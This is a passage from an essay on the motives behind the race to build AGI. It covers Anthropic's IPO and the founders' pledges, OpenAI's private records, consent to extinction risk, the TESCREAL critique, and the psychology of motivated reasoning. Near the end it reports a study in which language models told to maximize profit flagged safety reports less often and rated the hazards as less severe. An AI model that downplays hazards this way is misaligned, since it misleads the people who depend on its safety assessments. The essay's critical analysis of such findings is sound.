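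TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026) quotes Rami Elghandour, a biotechnology executive, as saying that making such a claim in a share pitch reeked "of desperation". The sale gave little sign of desperation. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Anthropic set the $83 price above the range it first suggested, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion. It initially sold 980 million shares for $81.3 billion, and the price rose 17 percent on the first day. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was almost 14 times that of a year earlier, so investors had good reasons to buy that had nothing to do with cancer.

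Investors' enthusiasm doesn't show that they dismissed the warning. Someone who believes there is a 20 percent chance that AI will kill everyone has no financial reason to avoid the shares, because if that happened every other investment would be worthless too, and one person's refusal to buy wouldn't make it less likely. The share price is therefore almost no evidence of how likely extinction is.

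### The company's defence

Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, lost their father to a disease for which a treatment arrived a few years later. He told this story when trading began, according to Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?* (2026). The loss is a plausible reason, apart from money, to care about faster medicine, and it may also be a reason to believe too readily that faster medicine is coming.

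Daniela Amodei argues in Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* that the benefits "are already starting to arrive". Claude has designed small proteins that latch onto a target, an early step in making many drugs. The World Health Organization's Africa office uses it to write reports on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour instead of up to a day. In Burkina Faso, aid workers used it to turn clinic registers into digital dashboards and spotted a surge of 25,000 pneumonia cases. These uses are real, and some probably save lives. But like the mathematical proofs, they come from models that already exist, so they don't by themselves justify building much more powerful ones.

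Amodei also promised on the day of the listing that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely for *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), concluded that the company would slow down only if the whole industry did. He also found that its central business plan was to use AI to build better AI, and that it expected to lose to its rivals otherwise.

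This is the best evidence on whether the promise of cures is a rationalization. If fear of losing to rivals is enough to keep Anthropic building, then proof that cancer won't be cured this decade wouldn't stop it. Mowshowitz's reading doesn't show that the founders are insincere about cures, since people can have several reasons for the same choice. The fear of losing to rivals and the wish to cure disease are also hard to separate, because curing disease is part of the company's plan for making a profit, as CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease* (2026) explains.

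### What the founders keep and what they have pledged

The sale came to 1.127 billion shares and $93.5 billion after the banks used their option to buy more shares, according to Anthropic (2026). Seven business partners, including Google and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares. Existing shareholders sold about $2 billion worth of shares, so nearly all of the money went to the company.

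The founders nevertheless became much richer on paper. Each of the seven holds about 240 million shares, according to *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At $83 a share, that stake is worth about $20 billion.

All seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the pledge at $79 billion before the sale, and at $83 a share it is worth about $112 billion. The pledge weakens the claim that the founders are motivated by money. But the prospectus describes it as voluntary and revocable, and each founder would still have about $4 billion after honouring it.

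The pledge has even less bearing on power. A special share gives the founders, as a group, 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder questions, and Sataua reports that a founder could give away 98 percent of his stake and still help decide how those votes are cast. A separate trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company, can appoint a majority of the board, though Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. A founder who wanted influence over AI would therefore have no reason to object to the pledge.

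Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also describes its directors' legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's stated mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. They have this duty because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation; directors of an ordinary company don't. Under Delaware law, however, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce it, so people who bear the risk without owning shares can't.

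### What OpenAI's founders wrote in private

Speeches to investors are weak evidence of motive because the speaker wants something from the audience. Private notes are better evidence, and Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made some public. Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and later sued it, along with Altman and Brockman, accusing them of abandoning its charitable purpose.

In May 2015, before OpenAI existed and before he had any product to defend, Altman told Musk in an email that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. He believed someone else would build it anyway, so he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first".

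Other documents concern money and control. In 2017 Brockman asked in his diary, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" The same year, he and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Musk they feared his terms could give him absolute control over AGI. They also asked Altman why he cared so much about being chief executive, and whether AGI was truly his main motivation.

The evidence has limits. Musk's lawyers chose which passages to emphasize, and OpenAI complained that they had quoted the diary out of context. Someone who wonders in his diary how to become a billionaire may also want to cure disease. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding, so the court never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its mission. The best-known passages are about rivals, control and money, and patients hardly appear in them. Brockman now speaks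 publicly about medicine, and TechSpot reports that in early November 2026 he said AI could eventually make death a choice.

Several people have acted on Altman's argument, and each time it has added a competitor. Musk and Altman started OpenAI because they didn't trust Google. The Amodeis and their colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic, partly because of disagreements over safety. Musk then started xAI in 2023. Each group could say that it would be safer than the others, and by that year the race had grown from one organization to four.

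### Consent to an imposed risk

Even a builder with perfect motives would be risking other people's lives. As described earlier, Häggström argues that the public must agree first, and that its agreement counts only if people understand what they are agreeing to. Anthropic's investors came closer to giving informed consent than anyone else, since they received 69,800 words about the risks and could decline to buy. But they could consent only to losing their money, and everyone who declined is still exposed to the same danger from AI.

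*Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), by the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by other people. A rule that nobody may ever impose a risk without permission would forbid driving, so Hansson allows the right to be overridden. In his view, a larger total benefit is not enough to override it, because adding up gains and losses allows one person's profit to cancel another person's danger. The exposure must be part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Driving can pass this test because the drivers who endanger one another can all use the roads, and even people who don't drive get food and ambulances that come by road.

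Advanced AI would be harder to justify under Hansson's test. A farmer in Malawi isn't building superintelligence, so she doesn't endanger anyone that way, and she has no say over the people who are building it. Whether the exchange works to her advantage depends on the size of the risk and on what she would get in return. Anthropic has set aside shares for a Public Benefit Fund. Sataua valued the fund at about $50 billion before the sale, and it would be worth about $71 billion at $83 a share. If the fund and the founders' whole pledge were divided equally among everyone in the world, each person would receive about $23. Most of the farmer's benefit would therefore have to come from cheaper goods and better medicine that reached her. Hansson's test might allow the risk if it were small and she could count on getting the cures, but at present no one can promise her either.

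### The people who die waiting

Defenders reply that a ban on superintelligence would also cause the deaths of patients, who were not asked either. The usual answer is that killing someone is worse than failing to save him. That answer fits a company that declines to build superintelligence, but it fits less well when a government stops others from building it. The government is then like a bystander who stops a man from throwing a rope to a drowning swimmer. The bystander needs a good reason, and he would have one if the rope might drag ten other people off the pier.

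Medicine already accepts slower progress to protect consent. Researchers could learn faster which drugs work if they tested them on people without permission, and some patients die waiting for treatments because they don't. Yet since the Nuremberg Code of 1947, doctors have treated voluntary consent as essential to experiments on human beings, and few people regard the resulting delay as killing. A defender of AI companies can answer that governments impose some risks on everyone without asking each person, for example by licensing nuclear power stations. That is true, but an elected government or its regulators approve those risks, and nobody has given AI companies that kind of approval to risk extinction.

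The two mistakes also differ in how far people can correct them. A parliament that has delayed superintelligence can end the delay next year if safety research goes well, although it can't bring back the people who died in the meantime. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to correct anything.

### How much risk the public accepts

Existing safety rules give some idea of how much risk societies will tolerate. In 2001 Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested that an industrial hazard should not normally expose any member of the public to more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent within a decade averages over 1 percent a year, at least 100 times that limit. The British limit applies to people who live near a factory or railway and get some benefit from it. Regulators are usually stricter about accidents that could kill many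 people at once.

Polls also suggest that most Americans prefer caution to speed. In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, 64 percent thought the development of superhuman AI should wait until it was proven safe and controllable, or never happen. Only 5 percent wanted fast development with little regulation. The institute campaigns for a pause, and its question mentioned no drawback to waiting, which made caution an easy answer. But in a Gallup survey from the same year, 80 percent of Americans wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, and 9 percent preferred speed. Gallup's partner was a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded to keep America ahead in AI, so the sponsor's bias probably doesn't explain the result.

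Neither survey asked people how large a chance of extinction they would accept, or told them how many patients might die during a delay. Most people who want AI to be "safe" could mean any chance of disaster from 1 in 10 to 1 in a million. To find out whether the public would take Bostrom's gamble, a pollster would have to state the odds, and experts would first have to agree on them.

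## Utopia as ideology: the TESCREAL thesis and the comparison with religion

Profit can explain why companies are racing to build AGI now, but not why anyone started before there was money in it. According to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, contributors to the first book on AGI, published in 2007, described general intelligence as an unpopular, almost taboo subject. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres think that the people who persisted were pursuing a utopia, and that the promise of it still keeps the race going. If they are right, cures for disease are only a small part of the good the builders are willing to take the risk for.

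### Seven ideologies in one acronym

Gebru and Torres published *The TESCREAL Bundle* in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. They drew on the writings of leading figures in the AGI movement, journalists' reports about who funded it, and histories of eugenics and related movements. Torres explained in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation with Gebru, that the acronym began as shorthand because listing everyone's affiliations had made the draft unmanageable. Bostrom, for example, is a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement in the 1990s, helped to found longtermism, and ran an institute that shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Torres had also been a longtermist for many years.

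| Ideology | Central idea | Start of the modern form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance their bodies and minds radically | Late 1980s |
| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespan can grow without limit through technology and free markets | 1988 |
| Singularitarianism | AI that improves itself will soon cause a break in history, the Singularity | 1991 |
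| Cosmism | Humanity's descendants should spread through space and re-engineer the universe | 2010 |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and many who do so conclude that AI matters most | 2009 |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good they can | 2011 |
| Longtermism | Effects on the far future should weigh heavily in decisions, or even dominate them | 2017 |

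Gebru and Torres treat the seven ideologies as one bundle because they find that all seven share the same ancestry, people, values and hopes. The shared hope is that "posthumans", far more capable than people, will fill the universe, and that AGI will solve the problems on the way. Torres calls transhumanism the backbone of the bundle and longtermism the "galaxy brain" on top. In *TESCREAL*, a later reference entry, Torres writes that the AGI race "emerged to fulfill the cosmic mission of realizing utopia".

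The links are clearest in the funding. Globaia records that the billionaire investor Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to the institute that Yudkowsky founded to work on superintelligence. Hassabis approached Thiel about funding DeepMind after a 2010 conference on the Singularity, and Musk and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn also invested. Anthropic raised $704 million within a year of its founding, including $500 million from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist whom a jury later convicted of fraud.

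Other links are much looser. Globaia lists a $5.16 million grant under Musk's company xAI, but the money went to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose director advises xAI. That standard could connect almost anyone in AI to almost anyone else.

### The descent from eugenics

Eugenics means trying to improve the human stock, traditionally by controlling who has children. Francis Galton coined the word in 1883. From 1909 to 1979 California sterilized people whom officials judged unfit, and Nazi Germany used the programme as a template. Gebru and Torres call this the first wave. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's 2025 summary of the paper, they date the second wave to the 1990s, when biotechnology had made it conceivable to improve people within a single generation. The biologist Julian Huxley links the two waves. He popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president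 of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Gebru and Torres trace a line from Huxley to Ben Goertzel, a transhumanist and Cosmist who co-edited the 2007 book and wanted to build "transhuman AGI".

They argue that old prejudices have survived in the newer movements. In 1996 leading figures on the Extropians' mailing list ranked races by intelligence. Bostrom, then a student, wrote a racist email that year, for which he apologized in 2023. In 2002 he listed "dysgenic pressures", the fear that less intelligent people have more children, among the threats to humanity's future, though he expected other developments to make it irrelevant. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, described a system for scoring people that deducted points for an average IQ. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from the research institute that Gebru founded, concludes that racism, ableism and similar attitudes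 "remain widespread within the movement to build AGI".

The historical link to eugenics is strong for transhumanism but weak for effective altruism, which began with charities that fight global poverty. Gebru conceded in the Truthdig conversation that the "REAL" part of the acronym "does not have to be transhumanist", although longtermists seemed transhumanist to her. She saw in all seven ideologies an urge to maximize some quantity, which is also a fair description of utilitarianism, a philosophy older than eugenics.

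Even if the idea of AGI came directly from eugenics, that would not make it a bad idea, just as Kekulé's dream did not make his structure for benzene wrong. Galton also pioneered statistical regression, and Ronald Fisher, another eugenicist, did much to develop the randomized experiment, but people don't distrust cancer trials for that reason.

The present attitudes matter more than the ancestry. Someone who thinks that clever people's lives are worth more is a bad choice to decide which risks everyone else should bear. But a few emails and a scoring system can't show how common such views are among the thousands of people who now build AI, though a survey of them could.

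Bender (2026) makes a related objection to the word "intelligence", which she calls an ill-defined concept "based on race science". The history of race science is a good reason to distrust anyone who ranks people by a single number. But the benefit argument doesn't need such a number, because whether a model can prove the Riemann hypothesis doesn't depend on whether IQ tests measure anything.

### A machine for everything

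Gebru and Torres's practical conclusion is about engineering. AI researchers disagree about what AGI is. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. A machine could meet that definition without having feelings, but Goertzel and his co-editor required a program with its own "worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions".

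Engineers test a product against the job it is supposed to do, such as the load a bridge must carry or, in the Swedish screening trial, what the software had to find. Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can design such a test for a system that is supposed to do everything, so the system is inherently unsafe. In 2022, Meta advertised its model Galactica as able to summarize papers, solve mathematical problems and more, but withdrew the public demonstration after three days because users had produced authoritative-sounding nonsense with it. Gebru and Torres urge researchers to choose "defined tasks for which we can develop safety protocols".

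They also think that the promise of a machine that can do everything draws money away from narrower tools. The technology chief of Lesan AI, a start-up that translates Ethiopian languages, said investors had backed out because they believed OpenAI and Meta had made it obsolete. Yet the large companies' models did badly in those languages. This is one man's account, but it describes how an inflated promise could do damage long before anyone builds the machine.

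The argument about testing is a good one, whether or not the idea of AGI has roots in eugenics. But it doesn't show that general-purpose systems can't do valuable work. Mathematicians could check the proofs of 2026 without knowing what else the models could do, and a hospital could test a general-purpose model on mammograms alone. Testing specific tasks works only while people choose the tasks, because an autonomous agent may take on one that nobody thought to test.

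### The religious comparison

Several scholars have compared the hopes and fears about AI to religion. The historian David Noble argued in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) that from the ninth century some Christian thinkers saw the practical arts as a way to recover the perfection that Adam lost in the Fall. He traced this idea through Francis Bacon and the Freemasons to the engineers of nuclear weapons, spaceflight, genetic engineering and AI. He thought it explained why grand technologies so often fail to meet basic human needs, since the people behind them wanted to transcend those needs.

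*Apocalyptic AI* (2010), by the religious studies scholar Robert Geraci, draws a closer comparison by setting the popular books of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec beside ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. The ancient writers felt alienated from a corrupt world, expected a perfect one to replace it soon, and hoped to live there in purified bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil expect machine intelligence to replace the limited world of biology, and hope to live on as minds copied into computers. Geraci also pointed out that such books help win prestige and funding for research.

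In *More Everything Forever* (2025), Adam Becker describes an "ideology of technological salvation" whose believers think technology can solve every problem and expect to escape all limits, including death. He argues that the belief is also good for business because it makes endless growth look like a moral duty. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) repeats a mocking name for the Singularity, "the rapture of the geeks", which refers to some Christians' belief that God will lift the faithful into heaven.

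These comparisons describe a secular eschatology, a story without a god in which history is about to end in salvation or doom, with little in between. The story begins with an imminent break. Kurzweil dates the Singularity to 2045, and AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) finds that many leading proponents of AI treat AGI as inevitable. The story also includes a few people who understand what is coming. O'Sullivan's 2025 essay in the magazine *Noema*, *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, describes Altman as a "reluctant prophet" who warns of the danger and presents his own company as the one fit to handle it.

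O'Sullivan thinks the sense that AGI is inevitable is manufactured. Investors fund AGI because it seems near, researchers follow the funding, and governments hold back from regulating their national champions, so other kinds of AI wither and the prediction starts to come true. This account is plausible, and it is also a reason to take the forecast more seriously, because the belief that AGI is near would make it more likely to arrive.

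Amodei himself has noticed the resemblance to religion. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he complained of AI leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, and called it dangerous "to view practical technological goals in essentially religious terms". Two years later he told investors about an "age of miracles".

The resemblance to religion is real, but accurate warnings have the same three elements. In January 2020 some epidemiologists correctly said that a pandemic was probably coming, that most people hadn't noticed, and that acting early would save a great many lives. Looking for religion in a speaker's vocabulary doesn't help either, because the critics' vocabulary also has a religious history. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* traces their talk of millenarianism to Christian debates of the early and middle twentieth century.

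It is more useful to ask what believers do when a predicted date passes. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, a review by Torres, lists Yudkowsky's early predictions. In 1996 he expected the Singularity in 2021, and soon changed that to 2025. He also said that nanotechnology would kill everyone by 2010, and that his institute would probably build a superintelligence by about then. This terrible record is a good reason to give his dates little weight. But in the early 2000s he reversed his most important belief and stopped expecting the Singularity to go well by default, which people whose faith is immune to argument don't usually do. And a forecast that has failed for decades can still come true, as recently happened with hundreds of open problems in mathematics.

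### What an almost infinite future would excuse

An ideology could lead to recklessness if its followers multiply a tiny probability by a huge number of future lives. Bostrom has estimated that the accessible universe could hold 10⁵⁸ digital people. If each of them counts as much as a person alive now, then raising the chance of that future by one part in 10⁴⁸ is worth 10 billion lives, more than the number of people on Earth. Torres asks "what exactly is off the table" for someone who believes that the end is paradise and justifies the means.

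The easiest harms to discount are those that humanity would survive. O'Sullivan gives the example of Boxtown, a largely Black, working-class community in Memphis, where he says Musk's AI company emits 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and other pollutants. Bad air in one neighbourhood is a serious harm by ordinary standards, but it counts for almost nothing when weighed against 10⁵⁸ possible future lives.

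Extinction is different, because it would destroy the future that the huge number depends on. Longtermism, the ideology critics blame most for the AI race, therefore supplies the best argument against rushing. Bostrom argued in 2003 that it was a strong reason to delay a dangerous launch, and he had to set future generations aside when he made his case for hurrying in 2026. Executives who promise cures to living patients also appeal to the present generation.

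Longtermism can still favour joining the race. The founder discussed earlier thinks that he lowers the risk of extinction by two percentage points if he stays. He might still hesitate to do great harm along the way if only the living count, but if 10⁵⁸ future people count as well, he saves 2 × 10⁵⁶ expected lives, and no fraud or pollution could outweigh that. But if he is wrong and his presence raises the risk by one point, he destroys 10⁵⁶ expected lives, so with stakes this large, whether he should stay depends on a small difference in risk.

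Gebru recalls someone telling her, more than ten years earlier, that even a minuscule chance of a hostile superintelligence made AI the most important thing to work on. Brennan's rebuttal in the magazine *Asterisk*, *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, replies that no significant number of people have rearranged their lives around such tiny probabilities, and that most people who worry about AI think the danger is likely and coming soon. Philosophers do argue about extreme cases, but Brennan says they generally treat the conclusions as paradoxes to escape from. Effective altruists call refusing to follow an argument any further "getting off the crazy train", though Brennan admits that nobody has a principled account of where to get off.

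Critics sometimes make the philosophers sound more extreme than they were. Globaia quotes Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill as writing in 2019 that "we may simply ignore" the effects of an action in its first 100 or even 1,000 years. They actually wrote that one can "in the first instance often" ignore them. The claim is still startling, but it is advice about where to begin an evaluation, not permission to harm people now.

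Brennan goes too far in the other direction by saying that the dispute is about facts and that the philosophy "doesn't really enter into it". In Bostrom's basic model, two people who agree about the risk can still differ by ten years on when to launch, because one of them cares about later generations and would therefore wait longer.

### Racers and prohibitionists in one bundle

The biggest problem for the thesis is that it puts Andreessen, who calls delay murder, in the same bundle as Yudkowsky, who wants a worldwide ban. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who disagree about most things, though a medieval peasant would notice that both believe in voting, free speech and equal laws. Similarly, Andreessen and Yudkowsky both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligence descended from humanity should spread to the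 stars. Brennan thinks the acronym is useful for pointing out such shared premises, but Torres is wrong to treat everyone who accepts one of the seven ideologies as a believer in the rest.

Brennan was writing in a magazine with ties to effective altruism, but similar complaints have come from elsewhere. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, who want a left-wing futurism, called the attack on TESCREAL a conspiracy theory that lumps together incompatible philosophies. They made the same argument in the 2025 Bungacast podcast episode *Are we living in fast times*. One reader of their essay replied that nearly all of the labels fit both Bostrom and Yudkowsky, so noticing an overlap was not conspiratorial. Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist website LessWrong, said he had never met a Cosmist, despite supposedly being great friends with them. The philosopher Seth Lazar called the thesis "highly polemical"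 and said it ignored many other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that whether something is polemical depends on who is judging it.

The reader and Habryka could both be right. A few central people may hold five or six of the beliefs while most members of each movement hold one or two. The label would then be accurate for the leaders but unfair to a donor who joined effective altruism to buy malaria nets. Self-description is an unreliable guide to who holds the beliefs. Truthdig's *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century* (2023) notes that Andreessen's Twitter profile once called him a "TESCREAList", but he may have adopted his critics' insult only to tease them.

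Torres argues that accelerationists and those who warn of doom want the same utopia, and differ mainly in how likely they think it is that AGI will kill everyone first. In a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Torres accuses the two of using the words "humanity" and "extinction" in ways that hide what they want. According to Torres, they also count posthuman descendants as "humanity", so they would not call it "extinction" if *Homo sapiens* died out after creating worthy successors.

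The evidence for the shared utopia is good. In 2024 the institute that Soares runs wrote that never building smarter-than-human systems would be "tragic". Yudkowsky has said that he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to create superintelligences who care about each other and have fun. He added that people do not face this choice, which Torres also reports.

The charge of concealment is weaker. Torres found these statements in public, and Yudkowsky has told readers elsewhere that he favours superintelligence later. Torres's review also makes one remark sound harsher, saying that Yudkowsky "callously suggests" clearing all the humans off the Earth and leaving it as a park. The review first quotes the longer passage, in which he begins with "Maybe there's enough real sentiment in people". He could mean that people would move away and preserve the planet because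 they loved it. Torres reads a lot into a rambling conversation by presenting the remark as part of a plan to eliminate the human species.

If Torres is right about what Yudkowsky wants, then Yudkowsky is a counterexample to the idea that belief in utopia makes people reckless, because few people have hoped for more from superintelligence or tried harder to stop it. Belief in utopia doesn't by itself lead people to race or to seek a ban, since a believer will want to race if they think the risk of catastrophe is small but will want a ban if they think catastrophe is almost certain.

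The shared vision does matter for what would happen after a pause. Torres wants a permanent ban, arguing that no one could ever guarantee control of a system that keeps rewriting itself, and that even a controlled one would lead to the end of our species. Yudkowsky wants to resume development once someone knows how to build such a system safely. Voters who support a halt because they want to keep the world roughly as it is therefore have some allies who hope to replace it.

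### Belief or business

Gebru and Torres concede that many people who work on AI have never heard of these ideologies. Their claim is about the people who set the goals and fund the work. But those people also have ordinary reasons to build AI, and O'Sullivan, who takes the prophecy seriously as a source of power, believes that the real motive is profit. His main evidence is the failed attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023, when OpenAI's board said that he had not been candid. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and within days Altman was back and most of the directors who had opposed him were gone.

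The episode is good evidence that financial interests prevailed over the board, but it complicates the claim that ideology drives the AI race. Two of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman had ties to effective altruism. Here, people close to the TESCREAL bundle were trying to restrain the company, while its investors wanted it to carry on.

Founders' writings from before they had investors to please can help separate their beliefs from their business interests. Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel, finished a doctoral thesis called *Machine Super Intelligence* in 2008, two years before he co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and recommended Bostrom's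 book *Superintelligence*. These men were thinking about superintelligence before it could make them rich, much as Torres maintains. But Altman's post was about danger and how to regulate it, not paradise, and it is hard to find any trace of eugenics in it.

Early writings are also limited as evidence, because someone with no company yet may still want fame or power, and critics tend to quote the founders who wrote about superintelligence rather than those who wrote about search engines. A fairer test would collect the early writings of everyone who later started a large AI company, remove the names, and ask readers to record which goals the writers mentioned.

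| What to look at | Expected if belief drives the race | Expected if profit drives it | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Founders' early writings | Superintelligence, for good or ill | Products and markets | Legg and Altman wrote about superintelligence |
| First investors | Believers | Ordinary investors | Many believers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Investors now | Believers | Ordinary investors | Mostly large companies and the stock market |
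| Outcome when belief and money conflict | The company gives up money | The company gives up the belief | Money won at OpenAI in 2023 |

The balance of funding has shifted greatly. Open Philanthropy, which is close to effective altruism, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. By O'Sullivan's figure, Microsoft has since invested $13 billion, more than 400 times as much. Anthropic raised $704 million in its first year, less than 1 percent of the $93.5 billion from its share sale. *Timeline of the AGI Movement*, a blogger's rough chronology, dates commercial interest in AGI to 2023 and 2024, and treats AGI as a contest between states from 2025. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese company DeepSeek, has also named AGI as his goal but has no known ties to any of the seven movements.

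Belief in an AI utopia probably did more to start the race than it does to sustain it. Even if Gebru and Torres persuaded the whole industry that this utopia is a fantasy, the data centers would still have paying customers and governments would still fear falling behind, so the race might not slow very much.

Belief could still matter in a few decisions. Most chief executives who halted their main product would soon have to answer to shareholders. Anthropic's founders have enough votes that investors would find it hard to make them continue. Whether they would stop may depend on what they expect advanced AI to bring, and on how sure they are that somebody worse would build it first.

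## How interest and hope bend judgments of risk

A founder's expectations for AI may depend partly on what he wants from it. Psychologists and economists have found in experiments that wishes and interests change how people interpret evidence, though most of their subjects were students with a few dollars or a course grade at stake.

### Believing as far as reason permits

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) gives the best-known account of how wishes bias reasoning. Kunda writes that people come to believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits". They search their memories for facts and rules that support the conclusion they want, and they accept it if they find enough to persuade a neutral observer. Their reasoning feels objective because they don't notice that a different wish would have led them to different facts.

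In an experiment Kunda published in 1987, men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when it described the danger as serious. Heavy and light users among the men did not differ in this way. The men presumably held the same prior beliefs about caffeine as the women, so those beliefs probably don't explain the women's reactions. This makes the experiment better evidence than many early studies of wishful belief, whose results Kunda admits prior beliefs could also explain.

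A 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper shows the limits she had in mind, because people accepted unwelcome evidence until they had a respectable way to reject it. The researchers gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment one study finding that it deterred crime and another finding that it didn't. After reading a single study, but before receiving a list of possible criticisms, people on both sides moved towards its conclusion. They later attacked the methods of the research they disliked, complaining for example that the sample was too small.

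If Kunda is right, wishes should affect judgment least where the evidence is decisive. A mathematician, for example, can hardly keep believing in her proof once the proof checker Lean has rejected it. But serious people's estimates of the chance that AI will kill everyone range from almost zero to near certainty, so someone building AI can find respectable support for whichever figure suits him. Intelligence and high stakes may not protect him from this bias. Kunda suspected that people who would suffer badly for being wrong might work harder to justify what they wanted to believe and end up more biased, though in 1990 nobody had seriously tested this.

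### Taking a side before reading the evidence

The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and their colleagues studied self-serving judgment using a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist wants $100,000 from a driver. They randomly assigned students to the two sides and gave everyone the same 27 pages of evidence. Before negotiating, each student guessed the amount awarded by a judge who had read the same pages, and earned a bonus for a close guess. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that the plaintiffs' guesses were on average almost twice as high as the defendants'. The judge had awarded $30,560.

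In a 1995 version, some students learned which side they were on before they read the evidence, and others only afterwards. Of the pairs who knew beforehand, 28 percent failed to settle, compared with 6 percent of those who found out later. Both groups had the same interest in winning when they negotiated, so the difference must have come from how they had read the case. The reasoning, as the economist David Autor explains in his lecture slides *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), is that it is easier to process information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate after making it. Someone who joins an AI company first and studies the risk afterwards is in the same position as the students who knew their side before reading the evidence.

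The size of the effect is uncertain. In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Pairs again settled less often when they knew their roles first, but the effect was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data mostly favoured no effect. They call the replication a success, but that seems too strong a claim for these results.

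Babcock and colleagues also reduced the bias by asking half the pairs in a new group of business students to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. Only 1 of those 23 pairs failed to settle, compared with 9 of the 26 other pairs, and the average gap between the two sides' guesses fell from about $21,800 to $4,700. Telling people about the bias had not worked in earlier research. They expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves.

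Professionals also make self-serving judgments. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, report self-serving ideas of fairness among teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, and Stark and Milyavsky, who study legal judgment, write that lawyers are prone to them too. According to *More Than a Feelin'*, an article on settling lawsuits, psychologists gave criminal defendants higher risk scores when they believed the prosecution had hired them than when they believed the defence had. Of these findings, this is the closest to AI, because an AI company's safety researchers also assess risks for their employer.

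Language models have no financial stake in a company, but they can show a similar bias. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) describes an experiment in which eight models assessed ambiguous safety reports from an invented maker of cleaning products, such as a report of rising accidents that a manager had played down. In 3,600 trials, adding an instruction to maximize profit cut the share of cases that the models recommended sending to the board from 74.4 to 60.5 percent. The models also rated the same hazards as less severe, although they may have taken "severity" to mean severity for the business. An instruction to put safety first had no comparable effect, and three of the eight models hardly changed under the profit instruction. This is weak evidence about human judgment. It matters more for a company that uses such models to sort its safety reports, because the bias could affect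 its decisions without anyone there wanting it to.

### From high benefits to low risk

People can be swayed by what a technology's makers promise even when they have no stake in it. They often judge both its risks and its benefits from a general feeling about it, a shortcut psychologists call the affect heuristic. In 1994 Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic found that people who liked a technology tended to rate its benefits high and its risks low, and people who disliked it did the reverse. Actual risks and benefits, however, should tend to rise together, because societies seldom tolerate a dangerous technology that does little good.

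In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000), Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues tried to show that feeling was responsible. They asked 54 Australian students to rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars and pesticides, and gave about half of them only five seconds per rating, too little time to weigh pros and cons. Excluding the two most extreme items, the average correlation between a student's risk and benefit ratings was −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it, a difference at the edge of statistical significance.

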